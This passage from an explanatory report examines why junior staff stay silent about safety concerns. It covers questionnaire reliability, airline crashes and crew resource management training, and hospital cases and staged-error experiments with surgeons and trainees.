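where k is the number of members per team, W is the variance within teams, and B is k times the variance of the team averages. Take the united team and a team that answered 2, 3, 3, 3, 4. Their averages are 5 and 3, so B is 10 and W is 0.5, and the intraclass correlation is 9.5/12, or 0.79. Had both teams answered identically, it would have been no higher than zero. Edmondson's figure of 0.39 for psychological safety lies well between these, and it justified her treating safety as a property of teams in that company. A researcher who moves the scale to another company has to check again.

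### Do the scales measure the right thing?

The most thorough check on these questionnaires is *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety* (Liu, Ein and colleagues, 2024), which covers 217 studies published up to October 2021, with data from about 504,000 people. Edmondson's scale, sometimes modified, was used in 55% of the samples. The other scales had two to 38 items. *Psychological Safety in Software Workplaces* (Santana, Monte and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 28 studies of software development and found that Edmondson's scale also dominates research on programmers.

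Reliability was acceptable, with Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure, averaging 0.81 across the samples. Alpha shows how closely the answers to different items go together. It follows from the same formula as agreement over a scale, with the average correlation between items in place of *a*. In Edmondson's original data the items had an average correlation of about 0.40, and seven such items give an alpha of 0.82. Fourteen items with the same correlations would give 0.90 without being any more relevant to speaking up. A high alpha shows that the items measure something in common, but doesn't show what that is.

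Liu and colleagues found little evidence and no consensus on that question. Some researchers treat supportive leadership, clear roles and a cohesive team as parts of psychological safety, while others treat them as its causes. About 85% of the studies did not try to validate their scale. Only six gave the same people the questionnaire twice to see whether their scores were stable, and the correlations between the two occasions ranged from 0.27 to 0.98. Every study relied on self-report, so none compared scale scores with an independent measure of safety.

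Liu and colleagues also found that safety scores had an average correlation of about 0.38 with measures of related things, such as trust, job satisfaction and team climate. They take this low figure as a sign that the scales are too narrow for a modern understanding of psychological safety. It could equally be a sign that the scales measure something distinct. If safety and job satisfaction had a correlation of 0.9, there would be little reason to measure both. Deciding between these readings requires a prior view of how closely safety should be related to the other measures, which the field does not have.

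Edmondson's scale received the lowest rating for rigor among the five named scales, and one by Detert and Burris received the highest. But the ratings depend partly on how researchers used each scale, including whether they changed the wording or ran a factor analysis, which tests whether the items form one group or several. A popular scale will attract more careless users, which can lower its rating. The Detert and Burris scale appeared in only five samples, so its higher rating is a weak reason to switch to it.

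Raw scores from different studies are not comparable. Liu and colleagues report an average of 4.63 for civilian samples and 7.39 for military samples, but they pooled scales with four to ten possible answers, and scales with more answers had higher averages. Edmondson's original scale stops at 7, so the military average would be impossible on it. A company whose teams scored 5.5 should therefore check which answer scale was used before comparing itself with others.

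### Hospital questionnaires

Hospitals have more specific instruments, which differ in whether staff describe the climate or recall their own behavior. The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire, which grew out of a survey for airline crews, includes statements about whether it is difficult to speak up about a problem with patient care in one's clinical area. The patient safety culture survey of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) has a group of items on open communication. In 2015, William Martinez and colleagues published two short scales for trainee doctors on the climate for raising concerns, one about safety and one about unprofessional behavior. The Swiss Speaking Up About Patient Safety Questionnaire (SUPS-Q) followed in 2017.

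| Instrument | What staff report | Climate or past behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Attitudes Questionnaire | Whether they agree with statements about their clinical area | Climate |
| AHRQ communication items | How often unit staff speak up or fear asking questions, and how open those in authority are | Mostly the unit's usual behavior, with no fixed period |
| Martinez scales | How far their workplace supports speaking up about safety and about unprofessional behavior | Climate |
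| SUPS-Q | How often they had concerns, raised them and withheld them in the past four weeks, and what the climate is like | Both |

The SUPS-Q comes closest to measuring silence, because it asks staff directly about concerns they withheld. Its climate section also covers resignation, which is close to futility. However, the measure relies on staff remembering and admitting that they stayed silent. Someone who talked herself out of a worry three weeks ago may no longer count it as a concern.

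How a hospital summarizes the answers can matter as much as which questions it asks. Users of the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire often convert answers to a scale from 0 to 100 and report the share of staff who score at least 75. By this measure, 60% of the split team above counts as positive but only 20% of the united team, although their averages are the same. A hospital that reports only this percentage could present the split team as an example for others to follow.

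### Vignettes, simulation and observation

When asked about speaking up in general, respondents each have to imagine a situation. One may think of a colleague's typing error and another of a surgeon about to operate on the wrong knee. A vignette, a short description of a specific event, gives all respondents the same situation to consider.

Schwappach and Gehring (2014), in *Silence That Can Be Dangerous*, sent four vignettes to staff in Swiss cancer care and received answers from 1,013 people, mostly nurses. In each vignette, a coworker made an error or broke a safety rule, for instance by forgetting to disinfect their hands. Each vignette had eight versions, which differed in three details, such as whether the coworker was a nurse or a doctor and whether the patient was watching. Respondents read one randomly chosen version of each vignette and rated the potential harm, how uncomfortable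 they would feel and how likely they would be to speak up. Because the versions were assigned at random, differences in answers between them can be traced to those details.

These details had a large effect. Depending on the version, between 45% and 81% of respondents said they would probably speak up about the missed hand disinfection. The two versions with the lowest ratings both involved a senior doctor. For a doctor who broke a safety rule during a lumbar puncture, the range was 59% to 92%. A single score for "willingness to speak up" would hide this variation. It would not describe individuals well either, since the correlations between one person's answers to different vignettes were only 0.25 to 0.31, so someone who would speak up in one situation may stay silent in another.

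Vignettes can also help distinguish failing to see a danger from being reluctant to mention it. In this study, managers and other staff rated the potential harm almost identically, but managers had about half the odds of reporting discomfort and 1.7 times the odds of expecting to speak up. Training junior staff to recognize hazards would therefore do little to close the gap.

The obvious weakness is that respondents are predicting their own behavior. Across all versions, 81% said they would probably speak up, but saying so in a survey carries no risk. Schwappach and Gehring found that respondents rated the potential harm at 6.4 out of 7 when the prescription error involved vincristine, a dangerous chemotherapy drug, compared with 4.8 when it involved a routine premedication. This difference shows that they read carefully and took the task seriously, but not that they would challenge the doctor.

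In a simulation, researchers stage an error, such as a wrong order from an actor playing a senior colleague, and record whether anyone objects and how clearly. They still have to ask silent participants afterwards whether they noticed the error. Simulations take a lot of staff time. Participants also know that nobody will be hurt and that the actor's opinion of them won't affect their careers.

Observing a real workplace avoids that artificiality. Satterstrom, Kerrissey and DiBenigno, for example, could follow what happened to ideas after they were first rejected. But an observer hears only what people say aloud, so observation works best alongside private interviews, as in Edmondson's hospital study.

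These methods have different errors, so a real problem in a team may show up in one and not another. A lab that wants to know whether engineers would challenge a launch could use a short survey to find teams with low or divided scores, add vignettes about its own launch decisions, and then interview people about concerns they had dropped.

### Good ratings alongside serious concerns

In a field study at a consulting firm, reported in September 2026, an employee gave a favorable rating and later voiced a substantive concern in 20 to 41% of sessions. Someone reading only the ratings would have missed these concerns. The percentages are shares of all sessions, so the share among sessions with a favorable rating must be at least as high.

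The employees may have answered honestly. A consultant can think well of her team and also believe that its current project relies on bad data. A rating is a summary, and people reasonably leave exceptions out of summaries. For safety, though, the exception may be all that matters, so a survey should include an open question about what worries the respondent, whatever the scores are.

People may also disclose different things to different listeners. *AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance* (2026) describes a randomized study of about 2,000 consultants at a global strategy firm that compares conversations with an AI system, surveys run by people, and no organized channel. Unlike a printed scale, an AI interviewer can follow up on a vague answer, but employees may see it as impersonal or as surveillance. Even if they tell it more, that would measure their willingness to confide in a machine,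 which may differ from their willingness to object in a meeting where the decision is made.

### Small, high-status teams

Measurement is hardest in a group such as a team of eight well-known researchers, because their manager can often work out who said what. Suppose four people average 6.0, a fifth joins, and the average falls to 5.2. If the others have not changed their answers, the newcomer must have answered 2. Edmondson had respondents seal their surveys in envelopes and coded them by team without identifying individuals, but that protects nobody if the manager receives detailed results for a very small team. People who expect to be identified have a reason to give safe answers, especially where speaking up is most dangerous, so the worst teams may have the most inflated scores.

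Companies often withhold results for groups below a minimum size or merge them with a neighboring team's. Merging can hide a team's low score. If eight people average 6.5 and three people in the neighboring team average 3, the combined score is about 5.5. Small teams also give noisier averages. If the intraclass correlation is 0.39, as in Edmondson's study, the formula used earlier for items gives a team average a reliability of 0.84 with eight members and 0.66 with three. A modest year-to-year change in a three-person team may therefore be only noise.

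Another difficulty is the ceiling effect, in which most answers are near the top of the scale, leaving little room to show differences. Senior, sought-after people may feel entirely free to attack each other's methods, and so give the maximum score of 7 for raising tough issues, but might never question whether the company should be building the product. Their scores could not rise if they began to question it, and might not fall if they were punished for doing so. Vignettes about the most awkward subjects are more useful than general statements because they are more likely to produce answers below the maximum.

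Finally, surveys of current staff leave out those who have quit. Suppose eight people on a team of ten answer 6 and two answer 2, so the average is 5.2. If the two leave, the average rises to 6.0, although nobody has changed their mind and the team has lost its only critics. A manager could mistake this for progress. To detect the problem, the company would have to compare the same people's answers over time and ask those who leave what they had stopped saying, preferably through someone with no control over their references or shares.

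## What did airlines learn about getting junior pilots to challenge captains?

Cockpit voice recorders on airliners in the 1970s and early 1980s kept about the last half hour of a crew's conversation, so investigators could hear whether anyone had warned the captain and how he had responded. In several accidents of that period, a junior crew member had mentioned the danger and the captain had carried on. The worst happened on Tenerife in March 1977, when a KLM captain began his takeoff in fog with a Pan Am jet still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the other plane was clear, and the captain answered emphatically that it was. The collision killed 583 people. Two later American accidents more directly influenced how airlines train their crews.

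### Portland, 1978

On December 28, 1978, United Airlines Flight 173 was approaching Portland, Oregon, with 189 people on board when its landing gear dropped with a loud thump. The lights that should have confirmed that all the wheels were locked did not come on. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas, DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979), the plane circled near the airport for about an hour while the crew checked the gear and the flight attendants prepared the passengers for a possible emergency landing.

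The plane had started circling with about 13,300 pounds of fuel and was burning about 220 pounds a minute, so it had enough for roughly an hour. At about 5:49 p.m. the first officer, who is second in command, asked what the fuel gauge showed. The captain answered "Five," meaning 5,000 pounds, or enough for 23 minutes. Soon afterwards he told the flight engineer to plan on landing in another 15 minutes with 3,000 or 4,000 pounds left. The engineer replied, "Not enough," and added that 15 minutes would "really run us low on fuel here." He was right, because they would have had about 1,700 pounds left. The captain still had him tell the company that they would land with about 4,000.

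The first officer asked about fuel again a few minutes later, and the captain sent the engineer to check on the cabin. When the engineer came back, he mentioned that they had "about three on the fuel and that's it." The captain said okay and discussed what to do if the gear collapsed on landing. When the first officer warned that they were going to lose an engine, the captain asked why, and the first officer said, "Fuel." All four engines stopped, and the plane crashed in a suburb about six nautical miles from the airport. Eight passengers, the flight engineer and a flight attendant died.

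The NTSB mainly blamed the captain, for not monitoring the fuel and not responding properly to his crew's remarks about it. It added that the other two crew members had either not fully understood how critical the fuel was or failed to convey their concern. The recording doesn't show which, because before the engines began to fail, nobody said how many minutes of fuel remained, and a person who only hints at a danger sounds much like one who has not yet recognized it.

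United's operations manual already required crew members to tell the captain immediately if they noticed a departure from safe practice, but this written duty had not been enough. The NTSB acknowledged that a captain's stature and management style can subtly pressure a crew to agree with him. It recommended that airlines train captains in participative management and other cockpit crew in assertiveness.

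### Washington, 1982

Air Florida Flight 90 left Washington National Airport in a snowstorm on January 13, 1982, nearly 50 minutes after ground staff had finished deicing it. The NTSB's *Air Florida, Inc., Boeing 737-222, N62AF, Collision with 14th Street Bridge* (1982) explains that the crew had left the engines' anti-ice system off and that ice had blocked a pressure probe in each engine. The cockpit gauges therefore showed full takeoff thrust (a pressure ratio of 2.04) while the engines were producing much less (1.70). The first officer was flying, but only the captain could decide to abandon the takeoff.

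While they waited in line, the first officer had called deicing "a losing battle" that gave "a false feeling of security." He had also asked whether to do anything special on the slushy runway, and the captain left it to him. As the plane gathered speed, the first officer looked at the instruments and said, "that don't seem right, does it?" Seconds later he said again that it was not right. The captain replied, "Yes it is, there's eighty," meaning their speed in knots. The first officer answered, "Naw, I don't think that's right," and got no reply. About nine seconds later he said that maybe it was right, and then, at 120 knots, "I don't know." The plane barely climbed, struck a bridge and fell into the frozen Potomac River. The crash killed 74 of the 79 people on board and four people in vehicles on the bridge.

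The NTSB calculated that the captain could have stopped safely on the runway even from 120 knots, and it named his failure to respond as a direct cause of the accident. It also found that the first officer had expressed his doubt clearly but not assertively. The first officer never proposed rejecting the takeoff. If he had, the captain might have acted, but this is speculation, and the Portland captain had not acted on the words "Not enough."

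He also did not know what was wrong with the gauges. The NTSB thought he did not need to, because noticing that something is not right is reason enough to reject a takeoff, and the crew can analyze the problem afterwards. Many office workers follow the opposite rule, described earlier, that you need solid data before speaking. The NTSB's standard makes sense when stopping causes a delay and continuing may kill everyone on board. Still, the investigators thought that these pilots, after waiting so long, were reluctant to go back for another round of deicing.

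By then more than two years had passed since the recommendation that followed Portland. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, had told its inspectors to urge airlines to provide the training but had not made it mandatory. Many airlines, including Air Florida, gave the training little or no emphasis.

### How junior pilots word a warning

Two accidents may not be representative. For a NASA study, *Crew Communications as a Factor in Aviation Accidents*, Goguen, Linde and Murphy (1986) analyzed recordings from eight, including Portland and Washington, and classified 1,725 utterances. They studied mitigation, which is wording that softens a statement to make it less offensive. "Close the window" is direct, "Would you close the window?" is mitigated, and "Please, would you mind closing the window?" is highly mitigated. To check their judgments, they asked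 six airline crew members to rate 31 sample utterances. The crew members agreed with them 80% of the time, which barely met the standard the researchers had set.

Crew members softened their requests to superiors more than superiors softened theirs to subordinates. The difference was clear in the six transcripts that the researchers set aside for testing, but not in the two they used to develop their hypotheses. Other crew members were less likely to take up a new topic when someone raised it in softened language, and captains were less likely to approve a softened proposal.

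Crews spoke more directly once they had recognized an emergency, which Goguen and colleagues defined as when everyone, including the captain, was attending to it. This suggests that warnings are likely to be least direct when they matter most, which is when one person has seen the danger and the captain has not.

All eight flights crashed, so the study cannot show whether softened warnings are rarer on flights that land safely. Crews may use the same indirect language every day with captains who take the hint. Ute Fischer and Judith Orasanu avoided this problem by comparing how captains and first officers generally word requests to each other. They distinguished six forms, which the table illustrates with invented examples of a first officer who wants the captain to slow down during an approach.

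| Form of request | Example |
|---|---|
| Command | "Slow to 140 knots." |
| Crew obligation | "We have to slow down now." |
| Crew suggestion | "Let's slow down." |
| Query | "What speed do you want here?" |
| Preference | "I'd be happier if we were slower." |
| Hint | "We're still at 170." |

Fischer's *Variation in Crew Communication* found that captains most often made requests as commands, which accounted for 36% of their requests and 10% of first officers'. First officers most often used strong hints (27%), such as reminding the captain of a target speed. When pilots talked about what they were about to do themselves, first officers checked that the captain agreed in 57% of cases, while captains announced their intention without checking in 91%.

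Fischer and Orasanu (1999), in *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, point out that a command creates a stronger obligation to comply than a hint does. A hint also requires the captain to notice the remark, realize that it describes a problem and work out what the speaker wants him to do. A captain with attention to spare can do this easily, but the Portland captain was absorbed in the landing gear.

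Fischer and Orasanu also found that even in high-risk situations, first officers hinted and captains commanded, and that national culture did not reverse the pattern. This is compatible with the finding from the accident recordings, because everyone can become more direct in an emergency while first officers remain less direct than captains.

### The development of crew resource management

A simulator experiment suggested that captains differ in how well they use their crews. Ruffell Smith (1979), in *A simulator study of the interaction of pilot workload with errors, vigilance*, observed airline crews on a complete simulated flight at two levels of workload. Crews made more errors on average when the workload was higher, but some made far more than others. The increase in errors was unrelated to how much their heart rates rose. How quickly crews made decisions, and in what order, seemed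 to depend on how well the captain managed the people and other resources on the flight deck. Teaching captains to manage these resources might therefore help, although the experiment did not test this.

In June 1979, the same month the NTSB adopted its Portland report, NASA and the airlines held a workshop in San Francisco on managing resources in the cockpit. The training that grew out of such meetings became known as crew resource management (CRM). It covers communication, teamwork and decision making, including how to challenge a colleague. United started the first comprehensive program in 1981.

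United based its course on a popular management theory that rates leaders by their concern for people and their concern for results. Other airlines copied it widely before anyone had shown that it worked. In *Communication Training for Aircrews*, Linde, Goguen and Devenish reviewed this course and the assertiveness training that the NTSB had recommended, and found no suitable program with proper experimental support. Assertiveness training came from behavioral psychology and focused on the individual's own needs and style, whereas an airline needs the whole crew to communicate well. Linde and colleagues also noted that airline crews rarely work together for long. A first officer may have met the captain an hour before departure, so they have to rely on habits they already share rather than on trust built up over months.

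Robert Helmreich, a psychologist at the University of Texas, and colleagues later described how CRM developed. The first courses tried to correct personal styles, such as the overbearing captain and the deferential first officer. Some pilots dismissed them as charm school. From about 1986, trainers focused on the crew as a group and taught briefing, decision making and awareness of the situation. In the early 1990s, they extended the training to flight attendants and other staff and gave more attention to automation. Some airlines then wrote the desired behavior into checklists and procedures and assessed it alongside flying skill. By the late 1990s, Helmreich and colleagues were presenting CRM as a way to manage error. They reasoned that even excellent pilots make mistakes, and that a crew can avoid some of them, catch others and limit the damage from the rest.

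A model called threat and error management extended this idea. *Culture, Error, and CRM*, by Helmreich and colleagues, divides events on a flight into external threats, the crew's errors, the crew's responses, and outcomes. At Washington, the snow was a threat and leaving the anti-ice system off was an error. The first officer's doubts gave the crew a chance to catch the error before it led to a crash. Under the first courses, a first officer who challenged the captain could seem to be criticizing his character. If everyone expects errors on every flight, pointing one out is part of the job, and a captain has less reason to resent it.

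### Graded assertiveness and the two-challenge rule

Graded assertiveness gives first officers a fixed sequence of increasingly direct statements. If they are only told to be more assertive, each of them has to decide, under stress, how blunt to be. The names of the steps vary, but a common version is probe, alert, challenge and take over. The exchange below is invented and uses the fuel figures from Portland at 5:49 p.m.

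| Step | What the first officer does | Example | Captain's inadequate response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Asks a question that draws attention to the problem | "How many minutes of fuel do we have?" | Says there are 5,000 pounds and returns to the landing gear |
| Alert | States the problem and its consequence | "At 220 pounds a minute, the engines stop in 23 minutes." | Says okay and keeps circling |
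| Challenge | Calls the plan unsafe and proposes an action | "Captain, it isn't safe to keep circling. We need to turn toward the airport now." | Says the cabin is not ready |
| Take over | Acts to remove the danger | "I have control. I'm turning toward the airport and declaring an emergency." | |

The first step is polite because the captain may have a good answer. If he says he has worked out the fuel and will turn back in two minutes, the first officer has lost nothing by asking. Each later step leaves less room for misunderstanding. After the alert, the captain no longer has to convert pounds into minutes, and after the challenge he knows exactly what his colleague wants. The first officer moves up a step whenever the captain's response is inadequate, so he doesn't have to decide each time whether he is angry or brave enough to continue. A captain who has learned the same sequence can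 also recognize "it isn't safe" as a standard signal.

By this measure, the Portland crew barely got past the first step. The first officer's questions about fuel were probes, and the engineer's "Not enough" was an alert without a deadline. Until an engine failed, nobody challenged the plan to keep circling.

The two-challenge rule limits how long the exchange can go on. If a pilot challenges a dangerous action twice and gets no adequate response, he assumes his colleague is incapacitated and takes control. Airlines have a medical reason for such a rule, since a pilot who has had a stroke may sit upright and appear to be flying. The rule also covers a pilot so fixed on one problem that he no longer takes in anything else. The junior pilot does not have to accuse anyone of incompetence, because he is following a procedure both pilots have practiced.

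The rule must define an adequate response as one that deals with the danger, such as comparing the suspect gauge with the other engine instruments. The Air Florida captain answered the first officer's second remark with "Yes it is," so a rule that applied only to silence would not have helped at that point. The rule must also give the junior pilot authority to act. At Washington, the first officer would have had to abandon the takeoff, which only the captain was entitled to do.

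The first officer also had little time. Just over 20 seconds passed between his first doubt and his last, and a four-step conversation would have used up much of the runway. The crew needs to agree before takeoff on a single word that means stop. The NTSB criticized the captain for not giving a detailed briefing, which should have covered how the two would coordinate if they had to reject the takeoff.

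Such a briefing is also the captain's best opportunity to invite challenge. "Speak up if you see anything" leaves the first officer to guess whether the captain means it. When the captain instead says, "If an engine reading looks wrong below 80 knots, call stop, and I'll stop," the first officer knows what to look for, what to say and how the captain will react, and he doesn't need to explain the strange reading. The captain must also keep the promise, because a first officer who calls stop and gets a lecture about the delay is likely to hesitate next time.

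Hospitals later adopted both the graded steps and the two-challenge rule. The final step, taking the controls, is the hardest to apply elsewhere because in many workplaces, including a launch review at an AI lab, the junior person can't take over.

### Did the training work?

*Team Training in the Skies*, a 2001 review by Eduardo Salas and colleagues, covered 58 published accounts of CRM training. Trainees generally liked the training, learned from it and behaved more as their trainers wanted, but the evidence did not show whether it made flying safer. In 2006, Salas and colleagues reviewed 28 more accounts from aviation, medicine, shipping and other industries. Trainees still liked the training, but the results for learning and behavior were mixed, and its effect on safety was still unknown.

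Paul O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Crew Resource Management Training Effectiveness*, combined the results of 16 evaluations that reported enough statistics and found that the training had large effects on attitudes and behavior and a medium effect on knowledge. The attitude results deserve the least weight, because pilots who have just finished a course on teamwork can tell how the trainer wants them to answer a question about whether first officers should challenge captains. Behavior is better evidence, because observers can see in a simulator whether a first officer speaks up. But both the first officer and the captain may behave better than usual because they know an examiner is watching. Sixteen studies are also few for training that airlines had been giving for more than 25 years.

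Trained crews still often stay silent. In *Silence That May Kill*, Nadine Bienefeld and Gudela Grote (2012) surveyed 1,751 pilots and cabin crew at a European airline about occasions when they should have spoken up about safety. Respondents said they had stayed silent on about half of those occasions. First officers and pursers (the heads of the cabin crew) stayed silent most often, and captains least. Respondents' main reasons were fear of damaging relationships, fear of punishment and operational pressure. The first two closely resemble the reasons office workers gave Milliken and colleagues, even though airlines had been teaching pilots to speak up for three decades.

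This result does not show that CRM failed, because no comparable survey exists from before CRM, when the figure may have been much worse. People may also remember the times they stayed silent better than routine remarks that a captain accepted at once. But the result is evidence against the assumption that people who have taken a course will speak up. An article published by the Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes aviation safety, makes this criticism of threat and error management, a model that relies on pilots to admit mistakes and share concerns. The article describes the model as little more than "hopeful rhetoric" when pilots do not do so.

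A dissertation by Kimberly Perkins, who analyzed data from 1,600 experienced pilots at a leading US airline, suggests that CRM has left out some necessary skills. She concludes that training in interpersonal communication, psychological safety, resilience and awareness of bias can reduce what she calls self-silencing. After a 2009 crash in which a first officer did not press the captain about continuing an approach with faulty flaps, the NTSB recommended role-playing or simulator exercises as well as more instruction, the Flight Safety Foundation reported. First officers would practice voicing concerns, and captains would practice leading in a way that supports them. The NTSB had made a similar recommendation thirty years earlier, after the Portland crash.

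It is hard to tell how much CRM contributed to the fall in accidents that its supporters often cite. The insurance broker Gallagher (2025) puts the US rate at 40 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and close to zero today, and lists better cockpit communication as one contributor. Much of the decline came in the 1960s and 1970s, before United's first course. Over the following decades, airlines also gained more reliable engines, better simulators, and instruments that warn pilots of high ground or an approaching aircraft. Most large carriers adopted CRM during the same period, so there were few untrained airlines left for comparison.

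Fatal accidents are also too rare for a single airline to detect a moderate benefit from CRM. Suppose an airline makes 500,000 flights a year and averages one fatal accident per million flights. It would expect five fatal accidents in ten years, or four if CRM prevented a fifth of them. Chance alone often moves such a count by two in either direction, so the count could rise or fall whether or not the training worked.

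Individual flights offer suggestive evidence that crew resource management (CRM) training works. In 1989 an engine failure destroyed the flight controls of United Flight 232, and its captain, Al Haynes, worked out with his crew and an off-duty instructor how to steer with the remaining engines. More than 180 of the 296 people on board survived the crash landing at Sioux City, Iowa, and Haynes credited CRM. Nobody can know how the same crew would have done without it. The case for the training rests mainly on the behavior changes evaluators observed, and on how little effort a few words from a first officer would have taken in the Portland and Washington crashes.

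## Why do clinicians stay silent when they see something going wrong?

Like a first officer, a nurse in an operating room may notice a danger that the person in charge has missed. This seems to have happened when Elaine Bromiley, a healthy 37-year-old, went into a private English clinic for routine sinus surgery on March 29, 2005. Her husband Martin, an airline captain, assumed that an investigation would follow, as it would after a plane crash. According to *How mistakes can save lives* (Leslie, 2014), a doctor told him that the health service didn't investigate unless somebody complained or sued. At his request, the clinic commissioned an independent review on the condition that it not assign blame.

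Martin Bromiley later described the operation in the aviation safety magazine HindSight (2017). The anesthetist put Elaine to sleep at 8:35 a.m. but couldn't fit the mask that would have kept her airway open. Within four minutes her blood oxygen had fallen to 40% (anything below 90% is critical). Two minutes later he called for help, and the surgeon and a second anesthetist joined him in trying to intubate her, or pass a breathing tube down her throat. After ten minutes nothing had worked, and the only option left under the guidelines for this emergency was to cut into the windpipe. The doctors kept trying to intubate her for another 15 minutes. She never woke up, and died 13 days after the operation.

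In *Independent Review on the Care Given to Mrs Elaine Bromiley* (2005), Michael Harmer, a professor of anesthesia, concluded that these doctors could very easily have opened the windpipe and that they seemed to lose track of time. The other staff had all the instruments needed ready and told him they were surprised that the doctors hadn't used them. Martin Bromiley's fuller timeline, which he later compiled from the review and the inquest evidence, records that one nurse announced that the instruments were available and the doctors ignored her. Another nurse arranged a bed in intensive care but canceled it after seeing the doctors' reaction. Leslie reports that she said they had looked at her as if she was overreacting. According to the inquest, staff "didn't know how to broach the subject."

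Both nurses hinted at the problem, but neither gave the doctors a direct warning such as "She's been at 40% for six minutes. The tube isn't working, and you need to open her windpipe." The first nurse also seems to have spoken before ten minutes had passed, when the doctors still had some reason to try a tube. Neither account mentions anyone repeating the message more forcefully as the attempts kept failing.

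A blunter warning might have failed too. The doctors were concentrating so hard that they may not have noticed the nurse was there. The team disagreed about who was in charge, and the lead anesthetist told Harmer that he had no idea how much time had passed. Harmer recommended an atmosphere in which all staff feel comfortable making suggestions. He also recommended that in every emergency one person keep the record and call out the elapsed time, which takes little courage when it is that person's job.

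One death cannot show how often silence harms patients. Harmer could not be certain that opening the windpipe would have saved Elaine Bromiley, and he was unable to interview the surgeon. Once staff know how an operation ended, they may also remember their doubts as firmer than they were. *Human Factors in Airway Management*, a review from December 2025, discusses a major investigation of severe airway complications in which an average of more than four human failures, such as poor planning or unclear roles, contributed to each event. Even when a colleague's hesitation plays a part, it is probably one failure among several.

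### Surgeons who asked for help

In the late 1990s, Amy Edmondson studied 16 hospitals that were adopting the same new form of heart surgery. The surgeon works through a small incision between the ribs instead of cutting through the breastbone, and so can see and feel far less of the heart. A balloon inside the aorta replaces the usual external clamp. The anesthesiologist follows the balloon by ultrasound as it goes in, and then the nurse and the perfusionist, who runs the heart-lung machine, help check that it stays in place. The surgeon therefore depends on what the others say. The manufacturer expected teams to match their usual operating time after about eight operations, but most took 30 to 40.

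Edmondson (2003), in *Framing for Learning*, compares four of the hospitals, to which she gave invented names.

| Hospital | Surgeon in charge | How the surgeon presented the work | What nurses said about speaking up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chelsea | Nationally known department chief | Technically undemanding; the team should know its job | One has to speak up, but chooses her moment | Abandoned |
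| Decorum | Department chief | A way to keep up with other hospitals | One might whisper to the anesthesiologist | Abandoned |
| Janus | Department chief | Better for patients, and dependent on a hand-picked team | One felt very comfortable speaking up | Adopted |
| Mountain | Junior surgeon, new to the group | A new way of working for the whole team | Everyone contributes freely | Adopted |

The surgeon at Chelsea had already done 60 of these operations elsewhere, but his experience did not decide the outcome. He skipped the team's rehearsal because he thought only the others needed training, and he did without an optional head camera that would have shown them what he saw. One nurse said she couldn't see whether an artery was bleeding, and nurses can't warn anyone about a problem they can't see, however safe they feel speaking up. The team talked more than usual at first, but a perfusionist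 said the old pattern returned after four to six operations.

The surgeon at Mountain said he had to become "a partner, not a dictator." He often wore the camera, and a nurse explained that this let others ask why he had done something. The whole team rehearsed and discussed how they would need to communicate. He then kept the same people together for the first 15 operations.

*Speaking Up in the Operating Room* (Edmondson, 2003) analyzed all 16 heart surgery teams, using 165 interviews. Teams that found it easier to speak up were more likely to adopt the technique successfully, with rank correlations of 0.55 and 0.47. Ease of speaking up was strongly associated with how the leader coached the team (0.70). Support from hospital management had no association with success, perhaps because heart surgery departments largely run themselves.

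Edmondson found that effective leaders gave people a reason to make the effort, usually the benefit to patients, and played down differences in power by admitting their own limits, asking for others' views and reacting mildly to mistakes. In one hospital, a surgeon had just removed a vein from a patient to use as a graft when a nurse dropped it on the floor. The surgeon said nothing and went back for another. Staff across the hospital retold the story, so many people who weren't in the room learned how the surgeon had responded to the mistake.

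Sixteen teams are too few to establish cause, and Edmondson presented her results as a test of whether the idea is plausible. People may find it easier to speak up when operations are already going well. Success also meant that the hospital kept using the technique, not that patients did better. At Decorum, the surgeon still cut through the breastbone, though with a smaller incision, and a perfusionist said the team saw this as safer. The strongest predictor of success was communication with other departments, such as cardiology and intensive care (0.66), so conversation inside the operating room was only part of what the successful teams did well.

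### Experiments with staged errors

In *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014), Barzallo Salazar and colleagues tested the effect of a senior surgeon's behavior by changing it and keeping everything else the same. They used a surgical simulator to teach 55 medical students that they had to burn tissue before cutting it. Each student then assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated fallopian tube removal. With 28 students, the surgeon followed a script that included encouraging lines such as "Your opinion is important." With the other 27, the lines were more like "Do what I say." Later the surgeon told every student to cut without burning. In the encouraged group, 23 students (82%) questioned the order and did not cut, compared with 8 (30%) in the discouraged group.

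Even with so few students, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 30 to 75 percentage points. The students had just learned the rule, so ignorance is unlikely to explain much of the silence. But no group worked with a surgeon who neither encouraged nor discouraged questions, so the experiment cannot show whether encouragement made students bolder or discouragement made them more timid. If encouragement made them bolder, every surgeon should learn to invite questions, whereas if discouragement made them more timid, a hospital could concentrate on the few surgeons who discourage questions.

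A friendly atmosphere may not be enough to get clinicians to speak up. Sydor, Bould and Naik (2013), in *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis*, put anesthesia trainees in a simulated emergency in which a supervisor ordered a blood transfusion for a patient who had refused blood on religious grounds. Wong (2015), in *Using qualitative and mixed methodologies to explore hierarchy in the operating room*, explains that the refusal was in writing and that the team followed either a formal, impersonal script or an informal, friendly one. Most trainees obeyed the order, and most did not question it even when the team was friendly.

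The surgeon in the student experiment explicitly asked for opinions, whereas a trainee may learn little from friendly conversation about how a supervisor will take a challenge. The order to cut without burning was also plainly a mistake, while some trainees may have agreed with a supervisor who wanted to save a dying patient. If so, they had no concern to withhold, so their obedience was not silence in the usual sense.

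How many people "speak up" in a simulation also depends on what the researchers count. *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm* describes 13 obstetric simulations with 39 participants, in which an obstetrician secretly followed a script with five clinical errors or lapses in professionalism. Staff with little authority mostly challenged these indirectly. *Facing hierarchy* describes how eight obstetric residents responded to a supervisor's dangerous decision. Some only reported clinical facts, while others arranged the facts to sway the supervisor. A researcher who counted only open objections would record much of this as silence. An indirect challenge can be sensible when the patient is awake and listening, but it works only if the senior clinician recognizes it as a challenge.

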